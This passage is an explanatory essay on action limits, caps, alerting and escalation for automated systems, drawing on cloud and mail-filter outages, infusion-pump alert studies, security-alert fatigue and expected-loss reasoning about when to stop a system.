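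A similar failure in February 2026 lasted more than a week. In its closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft attributed it to an updated rule for recognising suspicious web addresses, not to a learned model. The update was supposed to catch more sophisticated phishing, but the rule also matched legitimate addresses, and the filter quarantined the messages that contained them.

| Incident | Cause Microsoft gave | Duration | Repair |
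|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe links, April 2025 | Machine-learning model | 50 hours | A process called "Replay Time Travel", run on the affected addresses |
| Gmail senders, April to May 2025 | Machine-learning model | About 5 days | Return to the earlier model |
| Web addresses, February 2026 | Updated detection rule | 7 days 14 hours | Unblocking addresses and releasing mail |

The last duration includes the cleanup. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*, quotes an interim notice from when Microsoft was already releasing quarantined messages and checking that it had unblocked the legitimate addresses. The final step was to release the few messages that remained. So the rule may have stopped doing damage well before February 12. The closing notice doesn't give the time the damage stopped, the number of messages affected or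 the reason the repair took a week. Microsoft promised a preliminary report within two business days and a final one within five.

### Which caps could have caught these faults

None of these notices mentions a cap on the share of mail that the filter may mark as spam. Microsoft may have had no cap, or set it too high, or the cap may have tripped and nobody acted on the alert. The notices also don't report how much mail the filter normally marks as spam, so any example of a cap that would have worked has to use invented figures.

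The Gmail fault closely resembles the earlier example of a provider whose mail the filter suddenly marks as spam. A cap on the share of Gmail messages marked as spam is the obvious protection, but it could miss a fault that affects only "some users", as Microsoft said this one did. In the earlier example, the normal share was 20% and the cap was 40%. If the faulty model serves one recipient in five and marks all of the provider's mail to them as spam, the overall share is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%, and the cap doesn't trip. If the operator also measures each model version or group of servers separately, the share in the affected group is 100%, which exceeds the cap.

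To catch the Adobe fault, a cap has to group messages by the links they contain, because the affected messages could come from any sender. Suppose 2,000 of a million daily messages contain a link to Adobe, and the filter normally marks 2% of those as spam. If it marks all of them, the share of all mail marked as spam rises by 0.2 percentage points, far less than it varies from day to day. But a 20% cap on messages with Adobe links, measured over the previous hour, would trip about 11 minutes after the fault began.

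The operator can't reasonably set such a cap for every website, but it could do so for the few hundred that appear most often in legitimate mail. Some trips would be false alarms, because a large phishing campaign with links to Adobe would trip the same cap. Microsoft's explanation suggests that spammers were sending messages much like Adobe's at the time. A person would therefore have to look at a sample of the messages before deciding whether to return to the earlier model.

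A per-website cap would probably not have caught the rule update of February 2026 if the legitimate addresses belonged to many different sites. It would be better to limit each rule. For example, the operator could keep a list of addresses that have appeared in delivered mail for at least a month, and cap how many of them one rule may block in an hour. Once a rule reaches the cap, it could continue to block new addresses while a person reviews the listed addresses it flagged. This would weaken protection somewhat, because attackers also take over established websites.

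Limiting the rule is also safer than counting quarantined messages because several systems can act on one verdict about an address. In February 2026, the fault affected people sending mail as well as those receiving it. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge also automatically removes malicious messages and spam that have already reached mailboxes across an organisation. A cap on newly quarantined mail would not count these removals unless the operator added them.

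Wrong verdicts can also produce false alerts. During the Adobe incident, Microsoft's security software Defender XDR wrongly flagged links to Adobe documents as malicious. Microsoft's notices list false alerts about clicks on Adobe links as a separate problem, which began about 37 hours after the mail fault. An administrator who saw a quarantined message and a click alert could easily have thought that one confirmed the other, even if both came from the same mistake.

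Some of the harm happened outside Microsoft's systems. ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files, said its users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing confidential data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak. Returning to an earlier model can't undo such harm, which is another reason for a cap that trips within minutes.

### Facebook's spam filter, March 2020

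On March 17, 2020, Facebook's spam filter failed in a similar way, removing many legitimate posts, including news articles about the coronavirus. The company's public account consists mostly of short statements by Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity. He attributed the removals to a bug in "an automated system that removes links to abusive websites", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* (2020). Facebook restored the posts, but Rosen didn't say how many there were, how long the fault had lasted or how the company had found it.

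Facebook had just sent many of its human moderators home because of the pandemic. Its former security chief guessed that machine learning was going wrong with less human oversight, according to the AI Incident Database (2020). Rosen replied that the bug was unrelated to any change in the moderator workforce. Engadget's *Facebook bug marked legitimate coronavirus info as spam* (2020) reports this as a denial that greater reliance on machine learning was to blame, but his quoted words don't go that far. Rosen didn't say whether the faulty system used a learned model. Even if he was right about the cause, the absence of moderators could have delayed the bug's discovery.

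A filter for abusive websites should remove almost no posts that link to well-known news sites, so a cap on the share of these posts it removes would probably have tripped quickly. As with Microsoft, the public statements don't show whether Facebook had such a cap.

### A safety check that missed a zero

In December 2020, an automated system at Google cut the storage of the company's own login service because its safety checks didn't cover one kind of wrong data. The system manages quotas, which set how much of a resource each service may use. Its action was to reduce a quota, so the safety checks were the action limits. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* and SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quote Google's report, which gives this sequence:

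1. In October, Google's engineers registered the login service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts reported that the service was using no storage.
2. A grace period delayed the consequences until December 14.
3. The quota system then reduced the service's storage allowance, and its database could no longer record changes.
4. The data soon became outdated. For security reasons, the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so people couldn't log in to Gmail, YouTube or Google's cloud services.

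Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they "did not cover the scenario of zero reported load for a single service". This wording suggests that the checks might have caught a larger disturbance, such as many services reporting zero load at once. If so, they had the same weakness as a cap applied to all mail together, which misses a fault at one provider.

A rate cap on quota cuts would have helped only if it had also alerted someone. Suppose the system may cut a quota by at most 10% a day, and a service with a quota of 100 units really uses 80. The quota falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the service runs out of space on the third day. Checking against a second measurement would be more reliable. The quota system could look up how much data the database holds and never set the quota below that figure. It could also treat a reading of zero as missing data for any service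 that is clearly in use. Citigroup's trading software similarly treated missing data as a real value when it used −1 for a price it couldn't find.

Google staff describe a very similar incident from 2021 in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. An automatic quota reducer received wrong usage data for a critical service, which the article doesn't name, and calculated a quota far below the service's real needs. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that a person could intervene, but it sent no notification that the cut was pending. It then applied the cut and caused a significant outage.

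The article analyses the quota reducer as a controller that needs accurate feedback about what it controls. Google's engineers had put much more work into the algorithm that chose each quota than into the usage data it received, which came from several collectors and a complicated calculation. A team setting an action limit can make the same mistake if it chooses the threshold carefully but doesn't check how the software counts actions.

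In the December outage, people noticed the fault almost immediately because logins failed. Li (2020), in *Google fully explains what caused Monday's multi-service outage*, reports that engineers received an alert within a minute of the first effects on users, at 3:47 a.m. Pacific time. They found the cause and a possible fix by 4:08. At 4:22 they turned off quota enforcement in one datacenter, and when this worked they turned it off in the rest at 4:27. Error rates were back to normal by 4:33. Microsoft's mail faults, which produced valid scores and no errors, lasted for days. Part of the difference may be that an outage at Google affects far more people and gets more attention, but a cap on the share of mail marked as spam would at least trigger an alert when a fault produces no errors.

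During Google's outage on 14 December 2020, the software company GitLab couldn't report the problem through Google's ticket system because logging in required the service that had failed, according to GitLab's incident record, *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020). IT World Canada reports that the outage also affected some of Google's internal tools. An alert about a tripped limit should therefore reach people through a route that doesn't depend on the limited system.

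Google estimated that the outage affected about 15% of requests to its cloud storage. That average hid a much higher failure rate for GitLab, which noted in its record that nearly all of its own requests used one of the affected login methods.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200 features

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage because its software mishandled the breach of a limit set far above normal use. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of features, the traits it uses to make a prediction, and Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to all its machines every few minutes.

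A change to database permissions filled the feature file for Cloudflare's bot software with duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The software accepted at most 200 features, compared with about 60 in normal use. This limit restricted an input rather than an action, and Cloudflare had set it so that the software could reserve memory in advance. The incident is still useful evidence about what software should do when it reaches a limit.

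Cloudflare's account does not explain how the file passed 200 features. Cloudflare wrote that the file doubled in size, or slightly more, but doubling the normal 60 features gives only 120. To pass 200, the file would have needed more than 3.3 times its normal number of features.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one. The two proxies responded differently to the same file.

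| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Crashed | Kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero |
| Sites that blocked bots by score | Visitors got error pages | Rules blocked many real visitors |
| Sites that didn't use the score in their rules | Visitors got error pages if their requests passed through the bot software | No effect |
| Visible errors | Many | None |

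The old proxy did less damage overall, so during the outage Cloudflare's engineers moved two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy. But the old proxy's failure was harder to see, and it turned a missing score into a number that meant "probably a bot". It would have been safer to mark the score as missing and let each site decide how to handle those requests. A cap on the share of requests a site may block as bots would have caught this failure, since every request had the same score. Ordinary error monitoring was enough to catch the new proxy's failure.

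Both proxies could have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, as Google's engineers recommend for services that receive an implausible configuration. Bot detection would have been slightly out of date for a few hours, which would have done little harm. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the creation of new files at 2:24 p.m. UTC and distributed an earlier one by hand. Most traffic was flowing normally by 2:30, about three hours after the outage began.

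Much of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis. The software generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced bad ones, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This led engineers to suspect an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to fail at the same time. The crash message recorded only that the program had not handled an error. A message that the feature file had exceeded its limit of 200 would have pointed almost directly to the cause.

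The error handling also added load that slowed the traffic still getting through, because Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically attach extra information to unhandled errors and there were so many of them. An action limit can cause the same problem if it writes a detailed record for each of the thousands of actions it blocks.

Cloudflare's mail filter temporarily lost access to a source of sender reputations during the outage, much like the example filter whose reputation table comes back empty. But Cloudflare reported that the filter missed more spam, not that it marked legitimate mail as spam, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. The effect of missing data therefore depends on how the filter treats an unknown sender. A team can learn how its filter behaves before an accident by disconnecting the source in a test.

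### A quota checker that crashed

Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. In June 2025 it crashed, which took down many services. The booking company Ventrata was affected and reprinted Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On May 29, Google added code for extra quota checks. It released the code one region at a time, which normally limits the damage from a bug. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the new code crashed everywhere because it couldn't handle the blanks.

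Google had prepared an off switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new checks. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Even with the switch prepared in advance, it took about half an hour after the diagnosis to turn off the faulty check everywhere.

Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists the outage as lasting 2 hours 54 minutes, while ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* gives about seven hours because it includes the time that dependent services took to recover. In Google's largest regions, all the copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from, so engineers had to slow down the restarts. Full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

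Cloudflare had a similar problem in November, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard after the main repair. If the provider fault in the earlier example lasted a week, the mail filter would quarantine 490,000 legitimate messages, almost as many as the service normally delivers in a day. Releasing them all at once can also cause an overload, so the filter should release them gradually, perhaps starting with the newest.

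### Testing the breach path

The breach path is the code that runs when a system reaches a limit. A well-chosen limit trips rarely, so this code rarely runs. If a bidder's cap trips falsely once every 3.6 years and its engineers release software weekly, they make nearly 190 releases between false trips. Any of those releases could break the breach path without anyone noticing.

Testing with a harmless batch of orders, as suggested for Citigroup, shows whether the limit still trips. The cloud incidents suggest several further tests:

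- Give the limiter zeros, blank fields and duplicate rows instead of valid data.
- Exceed the limit by a little and then by a lot, and check that the fallback action works both times.
- Disconnect the source of the count while the system is running.
- Use the off switch and measure how long it takes to reach every machine.
- Restart everything at once with a realistic backlog.
- Check that the alert names the limit and the measured value, and that it reaches a person while the main login system is down.

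Teams can run most of these tests on a copy of the system. The last three also need occasional trials on part of the live service, because copies rarely have the same load or depend on the same login systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google's reliability engineers now require any tool that an AI agent uses in production to have a dry-run mode, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. This mode can test the breach path only if it runs the same checks, on the same data, as a real action.

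These tests are needed even with a gradual release. Google's faulty code spent two weeks in production without running, and then the policy that triggered it spread everywhere in seconds. Cloudflare also distributed its feature file quickly to all machines. A new value for an action limit is data, like that policy and that file, and many teams would probably change it less cautiously than code. Releasing the new value to 1% of the servers first would reveal a mistake, such as a share entered where the software expects a ratio, while the other 99% continue to filter normally.

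### Placing the limiter in the path of every action

A cap works only if every action passes through the limiter, so a limiter failure can stop every action. According to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025), every request to Google's cloud interfaces goes through Service Control. After the June outage, Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts and let requests through when a check malfunctions.

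The split matters because if the program's quota check fails open for an hour, some customers use more than their share, whereas if its authorisation check does, strangers may be able to read private data. Google's summary doesn't specify how it will treat each check.

An action limit that fails open, like Uber's, leaves the system without a cap whenever the limiter is down. The risk would be small if the limiter and the system it controls failed independently. Suppose the limiter is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the bidder runs away twice a year. The two would coincide about once in 500 years. But they may well have a common cause. A runaway bidder sends far more requests than usual, which could overload the limiter, and a bad price feed could crash a limiter that uses prices to calculate spending. In the worst case, every runaway would also disable the cap.

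The limiter can instead sit beside the path, where it reads a copy of the counts and triggers the fallback action when they reach the limit. If the limiter crashes, the system keeps working, and a separate monitor can alert an engineer that it has stopped. However, some actions get through before the limiter responds.

This delay matters much more for the bidder than for the mail filter. If a response takes one minute, the runaway bidder from the earlier example can lose about $3,300. The example mail filter wrongly marks at most about 380 messages in that time, and the operator can still deliver them. The bidder's cap should therefore be checked before every bid, with a small local allowance in case the central counter fails. A mail filter can usually check its cap without making each message wait, as long as it quarantines suspected spam instead of deleting it.

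## How people respond to alerts, and what that means for escalation

Reaching an action limit usually triggers an alert to a person, and hospitals have recorded in detail how people respond to such alerts. A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Before the infusion starts, the pump's software compares the dose with limits in the hospital's drug library. If the dose is above a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose and continue. If it is above a hard limit, the nurse has to lower the dose, cancel the infusion or stop using the library.

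### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Clinicians override nearly all soft-limit alerts on infusion pumps. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change in rate. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, but these figures are not favourable to the product.

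Hard limits produced fewer than a tenth of the alerts but accounted for 68% of the corrections that followed an alert. That figure may overstate their effect, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, even though a nurse could have switched the pump to basic mode, which runs without the drug library, and given the same dose.

Basic mode is common. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, found that 13% of about 370,000 infusion starts in one newborn intensive care unit used basic mode, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids the nurses needed. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, found that 34% of infusions at a hospital in Bogotá ran in basic mode during the first year of its monitoring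 system. A hard limit that people can easily bypass works like a soft one, so operators should count how often people bypass it.

The newborn unit's hard limits still worked well. Over three years, the pumps stopped all 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, about one attempt for every 2,300 infusion starts. Some of these doses exceeded the maximum by as much as 29 times. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill its tubing.

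Soft limits also did some good there. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts about soft maximums, but they cancelled or reprogrammed the remaining 2,093 infusions, 13 times as many as the hard limits stopped. Nobody checked how many of those doses would have harmed a patient. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, nurses also often overrode the alerts in an older study of pumps from 2002 that had no hard limits. Those pumps prevented several life-threatening events but didn't significantly reduce serious errors.

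### Whether the overrides were right

A high override rate can reflect good judgment rather than carelessness. Wong, Rehr and colleagues examined 1,525 alerts about high doses in a Boston hospital's intensive care units (*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, 2018). The alerts came from drug-ordering software, not from pumps. Prescribers overrode 93.0% of them, and two reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate.

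Many of the alerts were unnecessary. Nearly a third concerned continuous infusions, and prescribers were right to override 99.3% of those, because the doses generally followed the hospital's guidelines. All 262 overrides for insulin infusions were appropriate. Only 15 of the 1,418 overrides involved apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero. A much higher limit would probably still have caught a tenfold error and spared prescribers most of the other alerts.

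The study's evidence about harm is weaker than it looks. Wong and colleagues report 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, counting only overrides after which the patient received the drug. The higher rate comes from a single event in 20 inappropriate overrides, while the other ten events followed appropriate ones. If both groups had the same risk, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the 11 events followed one of those 20 overrides.

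An earlier study by the same research group gives better evidence. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that it covered five types of alert in intensive care. Potential or definite adverse events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, notes that about four in five of the overrides were appropriate. So most overrides are justified, but the others can be dangerous, and an operator can't identify them from the override rate alone.

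Removing the cause of the alerts may help more than urging people to take them seriously. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a health system that connected its pumps to its electronic records. Manual overrides fell from 2.6% one year before the program to 0.36% by October 2022. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

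### Security teams and controlled experiments

Security analysts face far more alerts than nurses do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's computers for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

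If analysts spent three minutes on each alert, the centre would need 150 people working eight-hour shifts on its quietest day and about 840 on its busiest. In practice, analysts leave many alerts unexamined. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring this as the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, so better detection doesn't easily solve the problem.

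Controlled experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between workplaces, but there are few in security. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which provides software and data for such experiments, says earlier research found that people perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms are frequent. It also says intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes an experiment in which two groups of analysts face the same attacks, but one group gets fewer irrelevant alerts. The researchers expected this group to be better at identifying attacks but no better at investigating the ones they found. The experiment was designed to test whether the researchers' method could detect a small change in a security operations centre's set-up, not to measure how much false alarms matter. If they are right, irrelevant alerts do harm mainly by making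 real attacks harder to notice.

People may also override alerts out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings after seeing only the first 18 of 711 may be an example.

### Comparison with a tripped action limit

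None of these people has quite the same job as an engineer who watches an automated system.

| Setting | How often alerts come | What the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pumps, all alerts | One for every three infusions | Entered the dose and knows the patient |
| Newborn unit, hard maximums | One in 2,300 infusion starts | The same |
| Security operations centre | At least 24,000 a day | Little about why the activity happened |
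| Bidding program with a cap of 1,600 | One false trip in 3.6 years, or several a year with big sales | Little about why the bids went out |

Like the security analyst, an engineer responding to a trip did not take the action that caused the alert. An engineer who dismisses a trip within seconds is probably guessing, whereas a nurse who overrides a warning often has a good reason. But the frequency of trips is much closer to that of alerts from the newborn unit's hard maximums, where three quarters of the reviewed alerts were real.

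The 90% override rates are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a well-set action limit, but a better guide for a badly set one, such as the cap of 1,095 bids an hour. That cap trips falsely about six times a day, so the engineer would get hundreds of false alarms before the first real fault.

Rare alerts cause a different problem, which none of these studies measured. An engineer who sees a limit trip once every few years may not recognise the alert, know who owns the system or remember how to stop it. Practising the response might help, but sending more alerts would not.

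### How many alerts a team can handle

If 40 alerts arrive each hour and each takes three minutes to handle, they fill all the time of two people. Two people would not be enough, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, even at 38 alerts an hour, two people would take an average of 28 minutes to start on each one. Three people handling 40 an hour would take an average of 80 seconds. Keeping three people on duty around the clock requires about 13 employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave.

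Action limits should produce far fewer alerts than this on average. The company with 200 bidders expects about one false trip a week. But if all 200 read the same faulty price feed, they may all trip their limits within a minute, and 200 separate alerts would take one engineer ten hours to handle.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a related problem in which a system refers uncertain cases to human reviewers. Each case gets a risk score, and the system handles those below a threshold and refers the rest. The system sometimes drifts and makes more harmful errors at the same score. More cases then need review, but the number of reviewers stays the same.

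The model has a capacity boundary, which an operator can calculate like this:

1. For each state of the system, normal or drifting, find the highest risk score that the software may handle alone without exceeding the tolerated cost of errors.
2. Count the cases per minute above that score. A person must review these.
3. Average the counts over the states, weighted by the share of time the system spends in each.
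4. Compare the result with the number of cases all the reviewers together can finish per minute.

If the required workload is below the reviewers' capacity, the operator can meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite. If it exceeds their capacity, either the queue grows without limit or the software handles cases that it shouldn't. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, so the operator has to hire reviewers or turn some cases away.

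Suppose reviewers can finish six cases a minute, and they must review three a minute in normal times and nine during drift. If the system drifts 20% of the time, the required workload averages 4.2 cases a minute, which is well below their limit. The average would reach six only if the system drifted half the time.

This average can hide long delays. During drift the queue grows by three cases a minute. Five minutes of drift leaves 15 cases waiting, which the team clears quickly. Five hours leaves 900, and the last of them waits two and a half hours. Both satisfy the same condition if drift takes up 20% of the time overall. Microsoft's mail filter faults lasted for days, so a team sized for the average could be far behind when people most need it.

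Wang and Rachev also simulated five reviewers who could each finish 1.2 cases a minute, with ten cases arriving. They give the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers working at that rate would finish six. The table shows their results for three ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold depends on | Total cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed) | 58.37 | 40.85% |
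| Length of the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Length of the queue and drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold was a weak baseline. On average, the five reviewers had only 0.22 cases between them, so they were idle about 96% of the time. The comparison with a threshold that already adjusts to the queue is more informative. Adding knowledge of drift to that threshold lowered the total cost by only 4% but cut severe errors by almost half.

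In the model, reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. The hospital and security evidence suggests that too many alerts make people worse at judging them, so a real team's reviews probably become unreliable before it reaches the calculated boundary.

### An escalation sequence

An alert should go first to one named person. When Knight's system sent 97 emails to a group before the market opened, nobody acted on them. With a single recipient, the software can also check whether that person has responded.

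The alert needs to include which limit tripped, its value, the current measurement and what the software has already done. "Bids per hour: cap 1,600, attempted 41,000, excess blocked, bidding continues at the capped rate" gives an engineer most of the important information. The alert can also include a likely cause, but below the measurements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

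The software should group alerts that probably share a cause before sending them, such as trips in the same minute by bidders that read the same price feed. In the newborn unit, a single patient caused 75% of one month's alerts, including 827 about two drugs. Each group should show how many alerts it contains and their total possible loss. The software can then rank groups by that loss, so one trip that could cost $3,200 an hour appears above 20 that could cost $50 each.

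The deadline for a response follows from the loss the owner is willing to accept. Under the cap of 1,600 bids an hour, the faulty bidder can lose $200 at once and $3,200 an hour afterwards. If its owner accepts a loss of $1,000, the team has 15 minutes:

1. At the trip, the limiter blocks the excess bids and alerts the engineer on duty.
2. After five minutes without an acknowledgement, it alerts a second engineer, who works in a different place and gets the message by a different route.
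3. After 15 minutes without a decision, it stops all bidding.

Acknowledging the alert should keep it from going to the second engineer, but the 15-minute countdown to the automatic stop should continue. People can acknowledge an alert on their phone and fall asleep again, or start an investigation that takes all night. Only a decision to continue, with a reason given, should cancel the automatic stop.

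The second recipient helps less than they would if the two engineers' misses were independent, because a phone outage or a public holiday can affect both. If each engineer misses one deadline in ten, independent misses would make both miss one in 100, and shared causes raise that rate. The last step therefore shouldn't need a person.

### Raising a limit and granting exceptions

The person who wants an action to go ahead shouldn't be the only one who decides to raise the limit that blocks it. For a routine increase, the system's owner can propose a new value and someone outside the team can approve it. In an emergency, the engineer on duty may need to act alone, but the override should last hours at most and a second person should review it the next day.

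A raised limit can change what a system is used for. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that lets customers send many more requests an hour to its AI model. Programs that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and some customers use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and helps other safety-critical customers find another system. Such a list of exceptions is best drawn up before a limit trips, when nobody is pressing for a place on it.

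Exceptions tend to stay in force for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a certain program or user. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. If a team adds two exceptions a month and they last as long as these did, it will have more than 60 in force after three years.

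Many of those exclusions may still be valid, since the program that caused the false alarms may still be in use. But maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique, which suggests they weren't reviewing the riskiest exclusions first. Adding an exclusion solves someone's immediate problem, but no one is responsible for removing it later, and doing so requires knowing why it was added.

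An exception with an expiry date ends unless someone makes the effort to renew it. The date should match the reason for the exception. For example, an exemption for a bulk mail sender might last until the sender has fixed its message format. The software can remind the owner a few days before the exception expires, so that the limit doesn't trip unexpectedly at night once it returns.

The log should record who made the change, who approved it, the old and new values, the reason and the expiry date. It should also cover changes to lists of exempt items. In SigmaHQ, 31% of the narrowing came from adding an entry to an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would not detect. Similarly, a mail filter's cap may stay at 60% for years while the list of senders exempt from it grows every month.

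### Drills

Drills give engineers practice with trips that rarely happen. Unlike tests of the breach path, they measure how people respond. A useful drill records how long the first recipient took to acknowledge the alert, whether the second recipient received it, and how long the team took to decide. The share of alerts that nobody investigated is also worth recording, especially if many arrive at once.

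Drills work better when the faults are realistic. Before a neonatal unit started using smart pumps, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* tested the planned limits on two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The researchers based the mistakes on the unit's own error reports, programming pumps at two, five and ten times the right rate and mixing up the rates of different drugs. A team that runs an automated bidder could likewise replay its last few incidents at several sizes. *SAIBERSOC* similarly tests security centres by injecting artificial attacks and checking what the analysts report.

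Frequent drills can become false alarms. If a real trip happens once every 3.6 years and the team holds a drill every month, there are about 43 drills for each real trip, and an engineer could reasonably assume that any alert is another drill. The team should therefore treat every alert as real until it has finished the first steps. Two or three drills a year, some at night, may be enough.

### When the fallback should be a stop

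The choice between stopping and continuing depends on the chance of a fault and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the trip means a fault, D the damage a fault does in an hour, and C the cost of stopping a working system for an hour. The system should stop if

p × D > (1 − p) × C.

If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would do $50,000 of damage an hour, and a needless stop costs $2,000 an hour, the expected loss is $5,000 an hour from continuing and $1,800 an hour from stopping, so the system should stop. The break-even chance of a fault is C / (C + D), where C is the hourly cost of a needless stop and D is the hourly damage from a fault. Here it is 3.8%, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate, because stopping would be the right choice at 5% or 20% too.

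This also means that nine out of ten stops will turn out to be unnecessary, even though each was the right decision. Engineers who see only the outcomes may conclude that the limit is useless and start overriding it, as clinicians do with soft limits. Even if software carries out the stops automatically, engineers who lose patience might reconfigure it. Showing them the expected loss from stopping and from not stopping could help.

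The answer can change as people investigate. Suppose the engineer runs checks that would find 80% of faults, and they find nothing. The chance of a fault falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

This is below 3.8%, so the system can resume before anyone has proved that it is healthy.

Stopping a broken spam filter also has a cost, because spam then reaches the inbox. D should therefore be the damage that stopping prevents, minus this cost. In the earlier example, a broken filter blocks 7,500 legitimate messages an hour. Suppose each blocked message costs $1 and each delivered spam message costs 5 cents. Stopping the broken filter prevents $7,500 of damage an hour but lets in spam that costs $940, so D is about $6,560. Stopping a working filter during a spam wave costs about $1,980 an hour, so the break-even chance is 23%.

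The chance of a fault is 42% if the tripped cap is the only evidence, so the filter should stop. If delivered mail hasn't fallen sharply, the chance falls to about 4% and the filter should keep running.

Slowing a system down is rarely the best choice when costs are proportional to activity. If the system in the first example runs at a tenth of its normal speed, the expected hourly cost is $500 from a possible fault plus $1,620 from lost activity. The total is $2,120, compared with $1,800 for stopping. Slowing down is better if the system can keep its most valuable actions. If a tenth of the bids bring in half of the value, the expected hourly cost falls to $1,400.

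### Investigating first or responding automatically first

The argument for investigating first is that software can seldom determine why a limit tripped. People often have information that the software lacks, such as the date of a sale. In the Boston hospital, a hard limit in place of the soft one would have blocked 1,259 orders that the reviewers considered appropriate, some of them for critically ill patients. Attackers can also exploit an automatic response, for example by flooding a mail service with spam to make it turn off its filter.

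The main argument for responding automatically is speed. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that companies use machine learning largely because it is faster and cheaper than people, so requiring a person to approve each decision often removes the reason for using it. People also can't really control a system that is too fast for them to follow.

Manheim compares three ways to restrict a fast system without involving a person in every decision. The first is a provable limit, such as a rule that a self-driving car must stay far enough behind the next car to stop in time. This requires an exact model of the surroundings, which an automated bidder or a mail filter doesn't have. The second is a fixed circuit breaker, like those that limit price movements in financial markets. It requires no model but gives much weaker assurance. The third, which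 Manheim proposes, is a "dynamic safety envelope" whose bounds change with conditions. Automated monitoring helps set the bounds, and people adjust them at their own pace.

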